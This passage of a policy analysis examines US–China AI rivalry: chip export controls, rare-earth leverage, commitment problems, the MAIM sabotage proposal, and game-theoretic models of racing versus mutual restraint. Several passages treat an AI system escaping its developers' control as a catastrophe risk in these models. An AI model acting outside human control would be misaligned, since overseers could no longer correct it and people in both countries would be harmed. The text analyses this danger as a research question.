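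On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department extended the controls to this rented capacity. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, chip exporters need a licence if a data centre anywhere in the world will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is a small amount for a developer, since DeepSeek used 2,048 slightly weaker chips to train its V3 model, released in December 2024.

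Rented computing power gives a supplier quicker leverage than chips it has sold. The supplier can end rented access in a day, but a company that owns its chips can keep using them after a ban and suffers only as they age. If rented capacity is a quarter of China's total, and the estimate of a sixteenfold American advantage includes it in that total, losing all of it would raise the advantage to about 21 times.

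Early signs suggest the rule will slow some Chinese companies. VOA relays a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model, expected in November, was behind schedule and could slip into 2027. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it is unlikely to explain all of that delay. A person familiar with Moonshot said if the company lost all its overseas computing power, its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of roughly every six months.

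Other developers are less exposed. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while others combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. According to Ahmed, DeepSeek is also rewriting its software so that it no longer depends on Nvidia's. China's industry still struggles to supply enough chips for training, and Triolo expects 2027 to show whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, the controls will have helped create a substitute that makes later controls less effective.

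*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, is less optimistic about such efforts, arguing that control over the inputs to a general-purpose technology gives durable power that tends to entrench itself. China's continuing reliance on foreign chips four years after the first controls supports this for now. But Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones, so the controls have only partly held them back.

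Evidence that China has conceded anything in return for chips is harder to find. The new rule names no policy that Beijing could change to regain access. But *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) points out that President Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology shortly before meeting President Xi Jinping, and this rule took effect on the day they met in Shenzhen. Trump may have wanted something to bargain with. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the restrictions economic coercion.

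"Coercion" better describes the rule's effect on smaller states. Companies now need American licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the chips are for American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. The Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or trade blacklisting. The United States is demanding that these governments police their own data centres.

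They have a lot to lose. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* puts data-centre investment in Malaysia since 2021 at 385.7 billion ringgit (about £71.5 billion). Shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to data-centre construction fell by nearly 20% the day after the announcement. Singapore opened talks with American officials rather than resisting. At about the same time, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

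### China's answer in rare earths

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals whose uses include the powerful magnets in electric cars and missiles. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, China began requiring case-by-case export licences for seven of the metals.

Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May. The United States responded by restricting sales of chip-design software and other goods to China, then lifted those restrictions in early July after China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the return of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful AI chip, to the rare-earths deal. In October, China announced much wider controls, which would have applied even to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. China suspended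 these controls in November, and the United States put on hold for a year a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones.

China thus used a supply cut to reverse or delay several American measures, which is a clearer case of economic coercion than anything the chip controls have achieved. It probably helped that China had little to gain from denial itself. Chinese companies earn money from selling magnets, so Washington could believe supplies would resume after a deal. But China's success was limited, since it mostly won back things the United States had recently taken away, and the ban on the most advanced chips stayed in place.

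By late 2026, the threat of Chinese rare earth controls was no longer stopping new American measures. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that on 9 November Beijing extended its pause on the October controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027. A week later, Washington issued the rule on overseas data centres. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule.

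China could easily have carried out that threat. Its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, imposed in December 2024 and later suspended, was about to come back into force. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that on 24 November China instead extended the suspension to 27 January. The next day, the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on China.

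China is cautious partly because a cut-off would hurt it too. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero advises Beijing to hold off on rare-earth controls, which NDTV expects would wreck the trade truce. China also extends the pauses for only two months at a time, which keeps its threat available at each round of talks. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) says the April 2025 licensing remains in force despite the pauses, and China still bans sales of the three other minerals to American military users.

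Other countries can weaken this threat, but building mines and refineries takes years. China does more than 90% of refining, and a little diversification matters most when one country's share is that high. Raising the rest of the world's share from 8% to 16% would double what buyers could get without Chinese permission.

The United States and China can therefore each withhold something important from the other, though neither can do so without substantial harm to itself. A frontier AI lead might change this if AI helped the leader design magnets that need no rare earths, or helped the rival make better chips. Either advance would weaken an existing threat without creating a new one.

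### Power from faster growth

AI could also make the leading state richer than its rival. Bhattathiripad and Veetil found that economic size is closely related to power in trade, almost entirely because the same loss in dollars is a smaller fraction of a larger economy. If two equal economies would each lose $200 billion by ending their trade, neither has an advantage. If one grows to twice the size of the other and the dollar losses stay the same, it would lose half as large a share of its output as its rival would.

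How long that takes depends on the difference in growth rates. The table assumes that the two economies start out equal and that the rival grows by 3% a year.

| Leader's annual growth | Years until it is twice the rival's size | Years until it is four times the rival's size |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 72 |
| 10% | 11 | 21 |
| 30% | 3 | 6 |

Even if the leader's economy were four times the size of its rival's, it would have only about the advantage that the stronger side has in the median trading relationship today. No large economy has ever sustained growth of 30% a year. If AI made the leader's economy grow two percentage points a year faster than its rival's, which would already be a remarkable effect for one technology, the leader would need more than a generation to double its size relative to the rival.

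These times also assume that the rival never gets the same AI. If the rival gets it six months later and then grows just as fast, the leader's economy stays about 3% larger at 10% growth, and about 12% larger at 30% growth. A short lead in AI therefore gives a state little extra economic weight unless the lead keeps growing or the rival stops.

Growth alone doesn't give a state control over a chokepoint. The Netherlands has a small economy, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Still, a chokepoint gives a small country limited power, since the United States pressed the Dutch government for years to restrict ASML's sales to China. A larger economy helps a state apply such pressure, pay for stockpiles and absorb retaliation.

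The leading state may not need extra growth to coerce a small neighbour. If the United States and Canada stopped trading today, Canada would lose about ten times as large a share of its economic activity as the United States would. Doubling the American economy would widen that imbalance, but Canada already has strong reasons to avoid losing that trade.

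## Fear before the facts are known: beliefs, sabotage and preventive attack

A government has to decide how to respond to a rival's AI lead before anyone knows what that lead can do. It acts on its own estimates of how far the lead raises the rival's odds (Δ), the rival's losses from the use of force (*c*), and how fast both are changing. All three are hard to observe. A government can count missile silos by satellite, but much of a country's progress in AI is in datasets, unpublished code and private computing clusters. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival has already broken into its systems.

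### A small chance of a large loss

Suppose a state holds half of a stake of 100 and believes there is a 10% chance that its rival's lead will become usable. If that happens, it will have to concede 30, the coercive transfer *T* in the threshold calculation, so its expected loss is 3. If the state cares only about its expected payoff, it should sign an agreement worth 4 even if signing creates this risk.

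Many governments would put extra weight on outcomes that leave them with almost nothing. Logarithmic utility is a simple way to model this. It counts every halving of what the state holds as equally bad, so falling from 50 to 25 is as bad as falling from 100 to 50.

| What the state might concede | What it would have left | Expected loss at a 10% chance | Certain loss it would accept to avoid the risk |
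|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 45 | 5 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| 49 | 1 | 4.9 | 16.2 |

Under this rule, the state refuses the agreement worth 4. As the worst case approaches ruin, the expected loss hardly changes, but the state would give up almost a third of what it has to avoid the risk.

Uncertainty can also create an expected loss where the best estimate shows none. Suppose the rival's lead would add 40 to its expected winnings, and the rival would lose either 20 or 60 by using force, with equal probability. The rival's average loss is 40, so a government that looked only at the average would conclude that it need not concede anything. But if the rival would lose only 20, the government will have to concede 20, so the government's expected loss is 10. If better intelligence narrowed the rival's possible losses to 30 and 50, the government's expected loss would fall to 5, even though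 the rival's average loss stayed the same.

### Why a promise not to use the lead fails

A promise never to exploit the lead would do little to calm these fears because, as in the two-period game, the leader would have to keep it after growing strong enough to profit from breaking it. Scholars call this a commitment problem. A state that expects to be much weaker next year may prefer to fight now, even if both sides know all the facts and would do better under a peaceful division.

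Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, gave a condition under which bargaining is certain to break down in this way. In the version that concerns war, a declining state and a rising state divide a territory again in every period, and a war gives the winner all of it from then on. The declining state will attack if:

δ*g* > (1 − δ)*p* + *d* + δ*r*

- *g* is how much the rising state's chance of winning increases in one period. Powell writes this as Δ, but Δ already stands for a lead's effect on even odds.
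- *p* is the rising state's chance of winning today.
- *d* and *r* are the costs of war to the declining state and the rising state, as fractions of everything they could divide.
- δ is the value each state puts on the next period relative to this one. It is close to 1 for a patient state.

If the declining state fights today, it can expect a share of 1 − *p* − *d* in every period. If it waits, it can at best get everything in this period and, in the next, everything except the *p* + *g* − *r* that the rising state could win by fighting. The condition holds when even this best case is worse than fighting today. The rising state would willingly give up more to prevent the war, but it cannot hand over more than everything in one period, and once it is strong it has no reason to keep making concessions.

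Suppose δ = 0.9, *p* = 0.5, and war costs each side 0.1. The right-hand side is then 0.24. If the rising state's odds jump from 50% to 90% in one period, the left-hand side is 0.36 and the declining state attacks. If the same change takes four periods, the left-hand side is 0.09. War is then no longer certain, but it is still possible, because the condition assumes that the declining state gets more from waiting than it realistically would.

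For very patient states, the condition that makes war certain is simply that the shift in one period is larger than the two sides' combined costs. Powell also showed that his general condition never holds when the states play the same game in every period. The institutionalists assume that kind of stability in their examples of cooperation, such as states leaving each other's satellites alone.

Powell doubted that power often shifts this fast. He had earlier suggested that differences in economic growth shift power too slowly to cause war through this mechanism, and noted that such models assume a shift without explaining it. His later article *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) extended the reasoning to first-strike advantages and to disputes over things that confer future bargaining power. The dispute over Taiwan might be an example, since the island makes a large share of the world's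 advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

The leads of 2026 do not look like a shift of 40 percentage points in a year, because Chinese models trailed by months and armed forces take years to field new systems. Such a shift is more plausible if AI automates AI research and each model speeds up work on the next, a process often called an intelligence explosion. Even then, the leader would have to field its new models.

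Nuclear weapons also make a preventive war less attractive. If war would cost each side half of everything at stake, the right-hand side of the condition is 1, while the left-hand side cannot exceed 0.45 when the odds start even. But a government that expected a rival's lead to end its rule might value what is at stake so highly that even terrible losses would be a smaller fraction of it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless, but note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

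In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney describes one way to make a promise more binding. The United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a successor without that restriction. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on itself. China would also need a way to confirm that the restriction was real and that no unrestricted system existed elsewhere.

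### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that fears a rival's lead in AI has less drastic options than war, including sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced a well-known proposal based on sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that expecting this would deter states from trying.

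The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could destroy the other without being destroyed itself. Hendrycks and colleagues presented MAIM both as a description of how states would behave and as a situation worth stabilizing. They combined it with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to remain competitive.

Delaney's list of possible sabotage includes cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, deniable damage to cables and power connections, assassinations of researchers, and conventional missile strikes. It ends with nuclear attacks, including an explosion high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the United States.

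An invented example shows why milder options make more believable threats. Suppose a rival's project might produce a lead that would make the trailing state lose 45 units of value. A cyberattack has a 40% chance of stopping the project, and the attacker expects to lose 3 units to retaliation. A missile strike has an 80% chance of stopping it, but the attacker expects to lose 40. If the lead is otherwise certain, the cyberattack prevents an expected loss of 18, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of the lead is above about 17%. The missile strike prevents an expected loss of at most 36, which is less than the 40 expected from retaliation, so it is not worthwhile unless the state puts special weight on avoiding ruin.

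In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of RAND researcher Michael Mazarr's main objections to MAIM is that it lacks credibility. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney answers this kind of objection by arguing that computing power is currently very concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage.

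Both claims can be true, depending on what sabotage has to achieve. Destroying a country's whole AI industry might require hundreds of strikes. Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI development by six months, and that might require damaging only the few sites that train the largest models. Since Chinese models have trailed by roughly four to eight months, a six-month delay could remove most of the present lead.

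Mazarr also doubts that either side would know when to act. Progress comes in many small steps, and spies are unlikely to report on it reliably enough to justify starting a war. In the example above, the attacker would need to distinguish a 10% chance of a decisive lead from a 20% chance. The leading state could exploit this difficulty by adding computing power gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a crisis.

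Delaney thinks a threat can deter without a clear threshold. Russia does not know exactly which actions by its aircraft would lead a NATO country to shoot one down, but the possibility still makes it more careful. Sabotage could also begin with small cyberattacks, which would show the leader how seriously its rival took the matter and leave time to negotiate. This works only if the leader correctly identifies both the attacker and the reason for the attack, so a data-centre failure that looks like an accident would not serve as a warning.

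The threat of sabotage may even encourage a race. If the first state to reach superintelligence could block any attack on its projects, each state would want to get there before its rival attacked. Mazarr expects both sides to watch each other with near-paranoid intensity and to be ready to strike on ambiguous evidence. He also points out that MAIM reverses the Cold War arrangement it is named after. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to stay ready to strike first.

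### Whether China would expect to lose everything

MAIM depends on what the trailing state believes, and Delaney tries to estimate what China would believe. He assumes that the United States leads, though he notes that the roles could be reversed or that Russia could be the saboteur. He asks whether China would expect "near-total" disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. He defines near-total disempowerment as the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power.

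| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment | 70% |
| If so, Chinese sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three happen | About 25% |

China might expect to be disempowered because a small American lead could grow quickly once AI automated AI research. Delaney thinks China would probably see this coming, because it would spy effectively on American projects and the change would take months or years. China would be no safer if the United States lost control of its AI. But Beijing might notice the danger too late, because more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. It might also trust its nuclear weapons to protect it.

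Even a frightened China might not attack, because it might expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. Striking civilian companies in another country would also break with what governments now consider normal, though cyberattacks are already common.

These estimates also imply about a 17% chance, which Delaney does not calculate, that Chinese sabotage works and the United States refuses to back down. That could lead to a much larger war. All of these figures are one researcher's judgements, and lowering each of the three estimates by ten percentage points would reduce the chance of a successful MAIM from 25% to 15%. The steps also affect each other, as Delaney acknowledges, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

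Delaney points out that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should want data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They should also oppose the strongest cybersecurity, because weaker security lets rivals see what a project is doing and stop it without missiles. But weaker security also makes theft easier for criminals and terrorists, as well as for a worried rival.

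### Whether delay or speed is the greater danger

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues that includes Fearon's essay on nuclear deterrence, Sarah Kreps argues for moving faster. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other.

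A faster and more open path to AGI would shorten this period. In Kreps's account, states would let others observe signs of progress, such as test results, computing power used, and energy consumption, but would not have to publish their models. She also expects AGI itself to help by simulating crises and warning leaders how a rival might interpret their actions.

Rendall and colleagues see the race itself as the danger. One side could lose, and the race could provoke a war or lead either side to build a system that nobody can control. A government that expects the winner to take everything has reason to spend less time on safety and to keep its progress secret. Secrecy would remove the openness on which Kreps's argument depends.

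Kreps is right that better information can reduce fear, as it did when the range of possible costs narrowed in the earlier example. But under Powell's condition, the declining state attacks if power shifts fast enough, even when both sides know all the relevant facts. Openness might make an attack more likely if a government learned that its rival was about to gain a decisive lead. Speed would help only if it brought reassuring information or if both states advanced together.

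The two sides of this debate also assume different timetables. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, there is little delay left to shorten, and most of the risk comes from how quickly states have to react.

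### Preparing to survive a rival's lead

A state can also reduce its fear by making itself harder to hurt. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. They want a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down. It draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when both superpowers built second-strike forces.

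Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is similar. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence on AI, keep up with the frontier, and invest heavily in protecting society. That investment would include dispersing data centres, defending infrastructure against cyberattacks, and practising how to operate with damaged systems.

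In the threshold calculation, such measures reduce Δ or increase *c*. In the earlier example, force cost the rival either 20 or 60. If hardened networks and dispersed forces cut the rival's possible gain from 40 to 20, the expected loss would fall from 10 to zero, and the state would not need to know the true cost. Resilience is therefore valuable when intelligence is poor, unlike MAIM, which needs good intelligence to work.

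Protecting American data centres would make Chinese sabotage less likely to succeed, but how China would respond is less certain. Protection would take away one of China's ways to stop a lead it feared, so China might act before the protection was complete, unless it had similar confidence in its own defences. A rival may also see continued investment at the frontier, which Mazarr advises, as an attempt to get ahead.

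Mazarr justifies his approach by predicting that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, and that no state will suddenly dominate. The experience of fielding new technology supports this prediction. If he is wrong and AI research accelerates sharply, defences that take years to build may not be ready.

### What Washington and Beijing appear to believe

American politicians have heard for some time that a lead in AI could be decisive. In 2024, a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Washington Times (2025) reported that RAND's Jim Mitre told a Senate committee that AGI might bring the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in September 2026 his administration was still citing competition as a reason not to regulate AI.

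American policy has been less consistent than these statements. The administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it had not fully committed to a race. A government convinced that the winner would take everything would probably not have allowed those sales. In November 2026, however, the administration restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Commercial pressure and trade negotiations seem to have influenced policy too.

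Beliefs about a decisive lead affect what people recommend. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants considered how the United States should respond if China reached AGI first. How seriously they considered risky responses depended on how large and lasting they thought the first state's advantage would be. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured action against China's AI progress. Participants also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether such an advantage was real.

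There is less sign that China's leaders expect one decisive moment. Mazarr says most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American-associated actors, many in the technology industry, had created almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance.

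Public behaviour is weak evidence of private beliefs. A government with too few chips to win a race has good reason to deny being in one, and secret plans would not show up in speeches. Still, in its known response to the November chip rule, Beijing threatened trade countermeasures while extending its pauses on mineral export controls. That looks more like a state defending its position in a long competition than one that expects to lose its independence within a few years.

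This could change even if the models do not. If American leaders keep saying that the winner will take everything, Chinese officials may start to believe them, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China might then feel compelled to race. In the first example, if such statements raised a government's estimate of the chance of a usable lead from 10% to 30%, its expected loss would rise from 3 to 9, and the certain loss it would accept to avoid the risk from about 4 to 12.

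## When mutual restraint is worth more than unilateral restraint

A government can fear a rival's lead in AI and still think frontier AI is too dangerous to build. Whether it gains by stopping depends on whether its rival also stops and, if the rival doesn't, on how much the rival could make it concede. The game below illustrates both cases with invented numbers and is separate from the published models discussed later.

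### A game with two developers

Two equally advanced states each decide whether to develop frontier AI. Each state that develops it gains *A* from uses such as medicine and industry. It also creates a risk of accidents, with an expected loss of *s* for each state, because an engineered disease or an AI system outside anyone's control could harm both. A state that develops alone gets a lead and uses it to extract the coercive transfer *T* from the other. If both develop, neither has a lead.

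| A state's payoff | Its rival develops | Its rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **It develops** | *A* − 2*s* | *A* − *s* + *T* |
| **It holds back** | −*s* − *T* | 0 |

Suppose both states are developing frontier AI today. If both stop, each state's payoff goes from *A* − 2*s* to 0, so mutual restraint is worth 2*s* − *A* to each. If only one stops, its payoff becomes −*s* − *T*, so unilateral restraint is worth *s* − *A* − *T* to that state.

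Mutual restraint is therefore worth *s* + *T* more than unilateral restraint. It also prevents the accidents that the rival's AI would cause, which is worth *s*, and keeps the rival from getting a lead, which is worth *T*. Because of *s*, a state would want its rival to stop too even if AI gave nobody coercive power.

The value of mutual restraint does not depend on *T*. If a government comes to think AI leads are more dangerous than it had assumed, it has less reason to stop alone but just as much reason to stop together with its rival. With *A* = 10, the values are as follows.

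| Accident risk *s* | Transfer *T* | Value of mutual restraint | Value of unilateral restraint | A state's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −2 | −6 | Develop |
| 4 | 30 | −2 | −36 | Develop |
| 12 | 0 | 14 | 2 | Hold back |
| 12 | 30 | 14 | −28 | Develop |

When *s* is 4, frontier AI is worth having despite its dangers, so the state gains from neither unilateral nor mutual restraint. Coercion makes the loss from stopping alone six times as large, but the state would not have stopped alone even without it.

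When *s* is 12 and there is no coercion, each state does better by holding back no matter what its rival does, so they need no treaty. If coercion lets a lone developer take 30 from its rival, the same situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A lone developer gets 28 and a lone abstainer gets −42, so both states develop and get −14 each, although each would get 0 if both held back.

When *s* is more than half of *A*, here 5, both states would be better off if both stopped. Without an agreement, each would stop only when *s* exceeds *A* + *T*. At *T* = 0, they therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when *s* is between 5 and 10. At *T* = 30, they face one when *s* is between 5 and 40, a range seven times as wide.

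### Greed, fear and trust

The transfer *T* gives a state two reasons to develop, because by developing it could extract *T* from a rival that held back or avoid losing *T* to a rival that developed. The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* calls such motives "greed" and "fear". Greed is what a player gains by cheating a partner that cooperates, and fear is what it saves by cheating when its partner cheats too. In the game above, both equal *A* − *s* + *T*, so a state has either both reasons to develop or neither.

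In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each state fears cooperating alone but would rather cooperate than cheat if it were sure the other would cooperate. An agreement may therefore need only to let each state see that the other is complying. That isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state that sees its rival complying still wants to cheat.

A small change in how accidents happen can turn one into the other. Take *s* = 12 and *T* = 10, so two developers together cause each state 24 in accident losses. A lone developer causes 12 and gets 10 − 12 + 10 = 8, so a state gains by cheating. Now suppose one reckless developer causes the whole 24 alone. A lone developer then gets 10 − 24 + 10 = −4, so a state whose rival holds back should hold back as well. If the rival develops, however, the state gets −14 by developing and −34 by abstaining, so it should develop.

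### When one reckless developer is as dangerous as two

In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) made this second assumption. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. They have equal chances if they choose the same pace, and a country that accelerates alone is more likely to win. If either accelerates, both bear the same loss from catastrophe.

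In this model, coercion makes winning worth more than losing. Suppose AGI is worth 50 to each country whoever builds it, and the winner then extracts 30 from the loser. Winning is worth 80 and losing 20. If accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, accelerating is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the harm from catastrophe is below 18, and in a trust dilemma if it is above 18. Without coercion, winning and losing would both be worth 50, and a country would gain nothing by accelerating.

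In this model, a country never gains by slowing down alone, because the full danger remains as long as its rival accelerates. Raising the loss from catastrophe from 25 to 1,000 raises the value of mutual restraint to each country from 25 to 1,000, but the value of unilateral restraint stays at −18. A government convinced by its own scientists that AGI could be ruinous would therefore have a very strong reason to seek an agreement, but still no reason to slow down without one.

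Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, in which AGI arrives in a random round and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until then. In this version, restraint gets harder as AGI seems closer. Suppose catastrophe means a loss of 10, so that accelerating alone brings a net benefit of 8 if AGI arrives, and each country sticks to one pace throughout. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both countries will keep to the baseline pace only if it earns about 0.9 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, the baseline pace must earn 8 more per round.

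A country that speeds up would usually expect to earn more from ordinary AI too, so this condition may rarely hold. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. That threat can work when AGI is a long way off and both countries would earn more in the meantime at the baseline pace than if both accelerated. Each must also be able to detect the other's cheating.

### The case that winning is not worth it

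In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the assumptions of people who favour a race to superintelligence to argue against one. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. If so, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A developer that avoids war might still lose control of a system stronger than any army. Even if it keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could use it against their own country's institutions.

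Katzke and Futerman concluded that states would prefer mutual restraint even to winning alone. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and a lone abstainer gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still good enough.

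The threshold is that low only because a state that holds back alone is assumed to do only slightly worse than a state in a race, which is surprising if the winner gets a decisive military advantage. If the payoff for holding back alone were −30 instead of 0, a state would need to be about 79% confident that its rival would also hold back. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but weak verification would no longer be enough. In the example based on the RAND study, with a catastrophe cost of 25, the required confidence is 72%.

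Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state that cares only about survival would build superintelligence. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds the system. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would lead either to an uncontrolled system or to Chinese domination. If the United States considers all these outcomes equally bad, it will build first. An agreement would change its decision only by bringing the risk of China building superintelligence below 10%.

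In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) began with a prisoner's dilemma that represents the view of people who favour racing, and changed one number at a time until it became a trust dilemma.

| Change | Both hold back | Lone racer | Both race | Lone abstainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing raises the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
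| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

These payoffs are meant only as a ranking. The first change makes a race worse for both states, but each still does better by racing. The second removes the temptation to race against a rival that holds back. It is essentially a claim that *T* is smaller than racers expect. For example, a state might dominate a rival whose AI is fifteen generations behind, but not one whose AI is a single generation behind.

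Only the final change makes a state clearly prefer joint restraint to racing alone. That change depends on benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research and less risk of war, that the authors describe but do not measure. A reader could therefore accept everything they say about the dangers of a race and still conclude that states face a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that these tables treat the rival's choice as fixed, although racing may convince the rival that it has to race too. But they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. Their argument supports seeking an agreement much more than it supports stopping alone.

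### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) presents a model with separate thresholds for joining a rival's pause and for pausing alone. It assumes that a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, with catastrophic results for both sides. A pausing state has no risk of losing control, but it is slower. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

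The paper's "winner's advantage" is close to *T*. An advantage of 0 means losing safely is as good as winning, and 1 means the loser gets nothing. The paper's formulas give the following thresholds for two evenly matched states.

| Winner's advantage | Racer's chance of beating a state that pauses | A state should match a rival's pause if catastrophe costs at least | It should pause alone if catastrophe costs at least |
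|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, a state that matches its rival's pause eliminates a 12% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses alone only reduces the chance from 15% to about 12%, because the racing rival will probably win. So a state has to think catastrophe is much worse to give up its chance of winning by pausing alone than by matching a pause. The last row assumes more uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Cutting corners then helps a racer less, so both thresholds fall.

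This result is less favourable to unilateral restraint than it sounds, because a pausing state in this model continues to develop superintelligence slowly and safely, and may still get there first. In the first row, it has an 18% chance of beating a racing rival. A state that gave up development altogether would have no chance, so the thresholds for stopping unilaterally would be higher.

Roussel and colleagues also found that a leader may pause while its rival races. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both moved at the same pace, and that catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win is good. Under the other assumptions of the first row, the leader should pause whatever its rival does. The rival should race, which cuts the leader's chance of winning to about 67%. A leader with a large enough margin can thus be better off pausing, but its caution encourages racing by a rival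 that has little to lose.

The paper argues that governments may be moving towards the conditions for a pause because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. It cites expert statements, opinion polls and government action such as the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. But most of the government measures it lists concern testing and research, and none required anyone to stop development. Progress that makes AI look more dangerous may also make winning look more valuable, which would raise the thresholds again.

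### Comparing the models

In June 2026, RAND also published *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), which analyzes a sequence of games between the United States and China. The first is a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both sides choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and repeated play each made competition worse, although institutionalists would expect repetition to help. The effect of repetition is consistent with the earlier trade game, in which a longer future increased the reward for eliminating a partner.

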